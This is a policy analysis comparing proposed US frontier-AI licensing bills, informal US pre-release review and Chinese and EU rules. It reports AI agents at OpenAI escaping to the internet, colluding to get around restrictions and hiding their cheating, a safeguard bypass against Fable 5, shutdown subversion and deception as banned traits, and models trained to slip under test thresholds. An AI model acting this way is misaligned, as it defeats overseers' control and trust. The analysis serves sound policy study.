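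Press accounts of the introduced bill describe the first definition more narrowly. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as applying to a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The broader wording, "match" and "a broad range", could arguably cover models that companies were already selling in 2026, which write software and solve mathematical problems as well as most professionals. Outperforming people at most tasks is a higher bar, but someone still has to decide what the tasks are and which people to compare the system with.

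### From a pause to a charter

The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. At the chip prices used in the SB 1047 example, a training run at the lower threshold costs about $14 million. The small model in the *Certified Safe* example, which would normally need no approval under that scheme, uses twice that much computing, so it would have to wait. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust the threshold as the technology advances.

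Stan reports that the pause would end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. If officials did nothing, the pause would continue. Congress could prolong it by not funding the department, or the Senate by refusing to confirm a secretary. Under S. 5616, by contrast, a model could go on sale if the reviewing office took no action. The bill gave that fairly small office a year to write its rules, and a new cabinet department would probably need longer.

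The default could also push the department to act hastily. Each month of delay would cost AI companies a lot of money, and an administration that wanted development to resume could hire quickly and write lenient rules. The bill's effect after the pause would then depend heavily on who was president.

Once the rules existed, the process would look roughly like this:

1. A company that wants to build or sell advanced AI obtains a charter from the department.
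2. Before developing a system, the company submits a plan.
3. The department monitors the system throughout its life for dangerous capabilities and supervises their removal.
4. The company obtains the department's final approval before it deploys the system to the public.

To allow monitoring, companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. That goes beyond S. 2938, which doesn't provide for on-site inspectors. A board of AI experts would give the new department independent scientific and technical advice.

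### Whether officials must approve a training plan

Accounts of the bill differ on how much permission a company would need before training. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a requirement that companies submit plans before development and get separate approval before public deployment, which makes the plan sound like a notification. Wilkins, under a headline about government permission to train models, describes a permitting process in which the department would issue credentials that let laboratories work on advanced AI.

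The two descriptions are compatible if the credential is the charter. Under that reading, the bill would require a company to get a developer licence from the government before training any system. Once chartered, the company could start training each new system after filing a plan for it.

It is unclear whether the department would also have to approve the plan. Roll Call's phrase "final approval" suggests an earlier approval, but this is weak evidence. Roll Call also says that the department would set the rules on plans, so officials might be able to decide the question by regulation. Either way, they would have some influence, because a company whose charter depends on the department would be unwise to go ahead with a plan that officials had criticised.

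Whether plans need approval or only have to be filed matters most for models that a company keeps to itself. The company with three models would need the department's final approval for the commercial model and the open one, but it would never apply to deploy the research model publicly. If plans only have to be filed, no official would have to approve the research model at any stage, although inspectors could watch it being trained and used. If plans need approval, the company would need a permit for each of the three training runs.

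A week after the bill's introduction, Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, another House progressive, proposed charters for far more companies. Her framework, set out in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the US. Chartered companies would face round-the-clock federal oversight, strict safety mandates and structural separation, which usually means keeping certain lines of business in separate companies. Taken literally, the requirement would apply to a start-up that sells appointment-booking software as well as to OpenAI. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework also covered more than frontier AI, but it was much narrower than Jayapal's.

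### Precursor traits

The Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, according to an article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. Between them, Reason and Roll Call identify five of the listed abilities:

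- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying the system's own functions.

The September announcement also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability that the bill would ban.

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, and deployment includes internal use. The ban would apply to research models as well as commercial ones, which closes the gap left by release licences. The ban on possession could also apply to people who had downloaded an open model's weights, and the ban on funding could apply to investors.

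A charter or an approved plan would apparently be no defence, so a developer would have to stop a run as soon as the model displayed a listed trait. But developers cannot reliably predict such abilities before training, and many would learn only from testing the model that they had broken the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that rules based on dangerous abilities give companies a reason not to look for them, and under this rule that reason would be very strong. The department's own monitoring would partly address this problem, since a company couldn't avoid a finding by declining to test.

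The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies could repair some systems under the bill. It would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence itself. A developer would still possess a model while repairing it, so the scheme needs some protection for companies that report a trait promptly and cooperate.

The penalties are the heaviest in any of the federal proposals. People who violate the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum under S. 5616. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Individual employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.

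### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies have admitted losing control of their models and should not be allowed to build more powerful ones until somebody else sets the rules. Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release of 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed during the summer. In OpenAI's case, more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. The release says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and exchanged messages acknowledging that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

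The incidents support oversight of training and testing, but they are weaker grounds for stopping every large run in the country. A legislature could instead require inspections and containment standards, which Representative Subramanyam wanted to add to the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors could answer that OpenAI already believed its test environment was isolated, and that nobody yet knows which standards would contain a more capable model.

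The press release also mentions that people have used AI to create new viruses, and concludes that AI could help develop bioweapons that might kill tens of millions. It is a large step from designing a virus that works to designing one that infects people and spreads, and the release offers no evidence that AI can help with the second.

The bill's sponsors also cite the companies' own promises. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" if its technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development". Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments, and that the bill would require the companies to keep them.

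Each company had promised to pause if it judged its own safeguards inadequate, whereas the bill would pause all of them immediately, whatever their safeguards. Casar argues that companies should not be making that judgement. He told reporters that voluntary commitments based on an industry's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", and in the press release he called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck".

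Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objected to gambling on the result. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking personally, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He thought a ban on developing superintelligence would be an improvement for the foreseeable future.

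Their support shows that some insiders also fear superintelligence. But both statements cover only superintelligence, which the bill would ban permanently, and not the bill's more contested parts, such as the threshold for the pause, the charter or the list of traits.

### Models that already have the traits

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. In a press release the day they introduced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both are traits listed in the bill, so Schlangen concludes that the leading laboratories' current models would be illegal by the sponsors' own description.

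METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the bill also covers systems that "automate" it, without a qualifying adverb.

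The objection is hard to answer given the wording that Reason quotes, and other traits raise the same problem. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person if a user asks it to play a con artist, and a poker program deceives its opponents whenever it bluffs. A court might rule that a trait counts only if it could lead to superintelligence. That would exclude the poker program, but a frontier model that writes research code would be much harder to exclude.

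Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has expressed enthusiasm about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. His statement about the pause, which has a compute threshold, doesn't settle how far the ban on traits extends. The sponsors could also accept Schlangen's reading and defend it. If current models can break into computers and help to build their successors, banning them until someone can remove those abilities is consistent with Casar's call to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control".

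Such a defence would leave the rest of the bill with little effect. If every frontier model has a banned trait, the department could approve none of them, and its charters and plans would matter only for weaker systems. The traits would also be hard to remove. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the underlying ability in place, as MIRI pointed out about open models in 2024, and the knowledge that lets a model repair software also helps it attack software. A workable version would probably have to ban a trait only above some measured level, which would require detailed standards that earlier licensing proposals also lacked.

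Schlangen also complains that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true of every kind of pre-approval, including the rules for new drugs and nuclear reactors, so anyone who rejects the bill for this reason would have to reject the others too. The complaint about criminal liability is more specific. The penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, and in American law recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer whose last model could help with hacking would find it hard to claim it didn't know the next one might too.

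In November Casar raised the possibility of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought such a bill might attract some Republican support in the next Congress. It would avoid arguments about chatbots that deceive people, but would depend entirely on recursive self-improvement, the trait that Schlangen finds most troublesome. The current text mentions it once, without defining it. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a new bill would need to specify how much of the work a human has to do or check.

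### Pausing in one country

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. They worry that foreign developers would keep working while American ones waited. President Trump had made a cruder version of this argument at the United Nations that week, saying that whoever wins at AI "wins" and that the US was leading China "by a lot".

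The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. It would also make export controls and coordination with allies part of US policy. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared the agreements he wanted with those of the Cold War.

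The comparison supports his case for negotiating more than his case for pausing first. The Cold War's main arms treaties limited both sides together, and the US did not stop building weapons while it waited for the Soviet Union to sign. Congress did put private nuclear work under strict federal control in 1946, long before those treaties, but the government's own programme continued. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would begin immediately, regardless of what other countries did.

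How much a pause would hurt the US depends partly on the size of the American lead. If Trump was right about its size, a pause of a few months would leave the US ahead and might make an offer to China more credible. But the bill sets no maximum length for the pause, so if the department took years to staff, the US could lose its lead before negotiations produced any result.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, called on 2 September for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. When the bill appeared three weeks later, he said its sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously. He did not endorse the ban, and said that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right".

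## Voluntary pre-release review by the US government

By December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills described so far, but US officials were already testing frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The government went beyond testing in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released and OpenAI, at the government's request, launched its next model to only about 20 customers. Both happened within weeks of an executive order that expressly did not authorise licensing.

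### Testing agreements since 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024, promising the government's US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under these newer agreements, government scientists test new models for security flaws before the public can use them.

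CAISI gets access to a model but has no power over its release, so if its testers find something alarming, the developer decides how to respond.

Outsiders learn little from the tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting and left out some frontier developers. The Commerce Department later took down its web page about the May agreements without explaining why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has also told CAISI, for national security reasons, to stop publishing reports on its evaluations.

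### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told officials to design a more regular process within 60 days. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), outlines three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
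2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is partly to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences first.

Under the order, the 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, though several press accounts describe them as running before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the full delay before a public launch could be much longer than 30 days.

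The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The threshold is based on what a model can do, which avoids the problems of counting operations, but it covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was only mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. An article from the AI Now Institute, a research group, concluded from press leaks that the framework did not seem to address many of the main safety concerns.

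As of mid-October, the White House had not published the framework, so nobody outside the process could check its contents. An official said it was complete by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, and the same official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, White House staff went over the text with companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies that were not invited did not know what was in it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

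Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts models with published weights, citing three people familiar with the policy. They add that open models were not yet as capable as the best American ones. That gap makes the exemption less risky for now, but a check before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them once their weights are published.

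For the company with three models, only the commercial model would go through the review, and only if its cyber capabilities were strong enough. The open model would be exempt. The research model has no planned release, so the 30-day period would never start.

The order neither requires companies to take part nor penalizes those that decline. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers stay out. However, the government has other powers over these companies and used one ten days after Trump signed the order.

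### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, US officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

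On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the US or worked for the company. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

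The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government published no assessment to compare with the company's.

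Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 still needed clearance from the Pentagon and the NSA. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks offline.

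This legal order went well beyond informal pressure, but its basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Lutnick relied on two powers, one to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and another over exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also concluded in three advisory opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

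Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping a dangerous release, because they don't stop Americans from using the model. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept selling Fable 5 to US citizens, some of whom could presumably use it for a cyberattack.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was under no government order when it launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June, after showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 customers had access, each with the government's approval. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described this more mildly, as a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

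The request followed concerns in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve customers one by one. It made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

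OpenAI could legally have refused. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened the company, but Anthropic had lost two models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could infer what might follow a refusal. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected a refusal to cause a longer delay. It also wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

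*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system. That description fits GPT-5.6 well, because for 13 days customers needed the government's agreement to use the model. Whether it fits the framework is less certain, because officials were still writing the framework when they intervened in June. Their dealings with Google in July seem to have been calmer. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

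### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, on how the companies supervise themselves. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

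The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says include internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the board. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. They agreed to set up internal teams to monitor their models' safety and to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The boards' reviews are also set for January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

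Each company has to choose its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard. The auditors also have less than four weeks to be in place, while the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers have at least a year.

None of the reported commitments requires a company to wait for its auditor before releasing a model, or to hold back a model the auditor considers dangerous. The companies did not give officials a veto either. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement and attended the August meeting, is not among the six companies.

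The accord could still improve safety. An internal team with authority might have responded differently to the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June, and skipping an audit would embarrass a company that has publicly promised one. The White House has also considered giving the accord legal force, but a legally binding audit would amount to approval only if the auditor or an official could stop a release.

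### Approval without published rules

A licensing statute would normally give applicants published criteria, a deadline for the decision, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. The review framework and the two interventions of June 2026 provided very little of this.

| | Review framework | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | None; the threshold is classified | None | None |
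| Time limit | 30 days of government access, then no stated limit | None; Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks | None; the preview lasted 13 days |
| Reasons | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" | No specific details in the letter | None published |
| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | A lawsuit | No formal decision to challenge |

Informal approval can work, in the sense that both companies did what officials wanted. It was also quick, since Fable 5's entire suspension took less time than S. 5616 would have allowed for a single review. Keeping the tests secret has some advantages too. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and publishing them might help foreign attackers.

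But a company cannot design a model to meet a standard it has never seen. Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. Anthropic may be exaggerating, but without published criteria it is impossible to tell whether officials would apply the same standard to its competitors. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy also affects competition, because the large companies have read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish it.

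Giving no reasons also invites suspicion. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the designation led some to speculate that the government was targeting the company. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later make targeting less likely, but a published explanation could have settled the question on the first day.

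The right to sue was of little practical use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel Lutnick's letter, arguing in part that he had exceeded his powers. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and any developer that will need officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason to do the same. Few courts would have reached a final decision before the controls ended.

The public also has no record from which to discover that reviewers let a dangerous model through. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify. Informal pressure works best on American companies that run their own services and have a lot to lose. It has much less effect on foreign developers or model weights already online, and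 a later administration could drop it without telling anyone.

Anthropic and OpenAI want a regular review process. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Large companies can afford to comply with such a law, and they would gain from knowing its requirements in advance. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step that would not need Congress. The Commerce Department would publish a technical threshold for models under its existing export rules, so every developer would know in advance which models concerned the government. But the department would still be relying on its disputed claim that letting a foreigner use a model remotely is an export.

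## Approval and notification rules in force in China and the European Union

While US officials were reviewing models informally, China and the European Union were already applying written rules. In China, a company has to pass a security assessment and file its service with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. In the EU, the developer of a very large model has to notify the European Commission but doesn't need its consent to train or release the model.

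### Filing a chatbot in China

China's procedure grew out of its controls on online information. Rules from 2022 made providers file their recommendation algorithms and assess their security if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply the same test, which in practice covers almost any chatbot open to the public. A generative AI product needs two filings, one for its algorithm and one for the generative service (Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*). The second is the more demanding, and works roughly like this:

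1. The provider tests its service against a national technical standard and writes a report on the results.
2. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the papers and tries out the service, and the national CAC completes the filing.
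4. The provider launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

A provider that gets no answer to its generative AI filing in China has no filing number and cannot lawfully open its service to the public, so the filing works as an approval rather than a notification. It is the closest thing to a release licence in force anywhere, although it covers services and not models. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and the filing commonly takes several months. The separate algorithm filing has a deadline of 30 working days once the papers are complete.

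An app that calls a model somebody else has already filed only has to register with the local office. This sensibly avoids a problem in ControlAI's plan, under which one popular model might need thousands of application licences.

### What the Chinese tests measure

The standard used in the assessment dates from February 2024, and a revised version became a national standard in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

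The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. People check the answers to a random sample of 1,000 or more, and at least 90% have to be acceptable. A separate set of questions tests refusals. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Under the standard, a provider also should not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

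These pass marks make sense for embarrassing or forbidden speech, where regulators can tolerate occasional failures and have them corrected, but they would be far too low for catastrophic risks. A model could pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, when even one useful answer about a pandemic pathogen might be unacceptable. The tests also measure what a model says to an ordinary user. They are not designed to show what it could do with its safeguards removed, or whether it would break out of a test environment.

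Content problems are also easy to fix. A provider that fails can add keywords to its filter or train the model to refuse more questions, then reapply with the same model. If a US authority found a dangerous ability in a finished model, the problem would be harder to fix, because refusal training leaves the ability in place.

### More than 1,200 services

The CAC had completed filings for 64 services by December 2023 and a total of 302 a year later (Cui, China Daily, 2025). It added 446 in 2025, for a total of 748 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, plus 955 apps registered locally (CAC, *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services* for September and October 2026). The regulator therefore completed about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025.

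Epoch AI projected far fewer models above the usual US threshold than China handles, so the number of applications alone would not overwhelm an American authority. But China manages its volume by having the provider do most of the testing and by dividing the work among provincial offices. A serious search for dangerous abilities takes scarce experts much longer than checking 1,000 answers.

The announcement counts completed filings but not refusals or withdrawn applications, so outsiders can't work out how often the CAC turns a service down. It also records only one changed filing in two months, against 133 new ones. Since companies update their models constantly, this suggests that most updates never go back for review. Many products also seem to ignore the rules altogether. The law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* for July 2026 mentions an official campaign that dealt with more than 14,000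 offending AI products in its first phase, over six times the number of filed services and registered apps combined. Some of these products may have broken other rules.

### No permit for training

The Interim Measures do not apply to AI that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore start a training run of any size without a permit and use the resulting model internally without a time limit. If it wants to launch the model publicly, officials then check whether it complied with the rules on training data, after it has already paid for the run.

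China's rule changes in 2026 have mostly brought more types of services under supervision. The CAC's September–October list includes three services that run on phones and one that imitates human companionship, a category that has had its own regulation since July. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January, and in July China's planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law. None of these changes introduced a permit requirement for training, although the general law could.

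### Notifying the Commission at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced and poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. This presumption would apply to the small model in the *Certified Safe* example.

The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model crosses the threshold or the developer knows that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The notice includes an estimate of the computing used and how it was calculated (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). Since developers plan large runs well in advance, the notice should normally arrive before training starts. But two weeks would be too long if a developer decided suddenly to start a run, because a cluster capable of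 10^20 operations per second, working at a third of full speed, reaches 10^25 operations in about three and a half days.

The developer can argue in its notice that the model is less capable than its size suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the day the model met the threshold, so the developer gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. SB 1047 and the Romney framework included no such power.

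The developer can start training without waiting for a reply, but a model above the threshold carries four continuing duties. The developer has to:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

Open models classified as posing systemic risk are not exempt from these duties. Developers initially assess their own compliance, either by following a code of practice or by explaining why another method is adequate.

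Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains another company's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to the retraining threshold in SB 1047. The rule is easy to apply, but much less retraining is enough to strip the safeguards from an open model.

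### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for the source code, the weights and the same level of access as the developer's own staff for an evaluation. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal the tests, which stops the developer from training its next model to pass them.

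If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the European Commission can tell the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under *Article 93* of the Act, and may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, roughly the cost of a training run in the earlier examples.

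The implementing regulation gives the Commission one power it can use before a model's release. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures that keep the model off the market. An order requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would depend only on the danger. The difference may be small in practice, because failing to reduce a systemic risk is itself a breach of the AI Act. But a developer that had done everything the AI Act required would have an argument against an order, even if its model seemed dangerous.

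The Commission has been gentle so far. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. On 11 September, in response to a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

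Staffing may limit how often the EU uses its stronger powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people a few days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). S. 5616 would have let its office hire up to 50 specialists outside the usual hiring rules, even though its threshold was ten times as high as the EU's.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

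The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began, through the Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026. The law postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028, and banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions neither the notification duty nor the 10^25 threshold in the reasons it gives for its changes.

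The amendments increased the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now also oversees most AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. The Commission will be responsible for any outside assessment such a system needs before it can go on sale. This is pre-approval, but it applies to certain high-risk products and not to the models they are built on.

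### The company with three models, in Beijing and Brussels

Suppose the company with three models did business in both places. The table leaves out interim measures and other emergency powers.

| Step | China | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting the three training runs | No permission or notice | Notice for models meant for the EU market; no need to wait |
| Using the research model internally | No filing | Usually outside the rules, unless a service to customers depends on it |
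| Selling access to the commercial model | Assessment and filing before launch | Free to launch, subject to the four duties |
| Publishing the open model's weights | Filing for a public service that uses the model | Free to publish, subject to the four duties |

It is again unclear whether the rules cover the research model. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A research model that writes code for the commercial model might qualify, but a company could argue that it was only an experiment.

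*EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Stage* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied, but it is doubtful whether it covered the research model mainly responsible. The FRONTIER Act would be clearer, since it requires developers to report loss of control over a model whether or not they plan to sell it.

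### What would carry over to the United States

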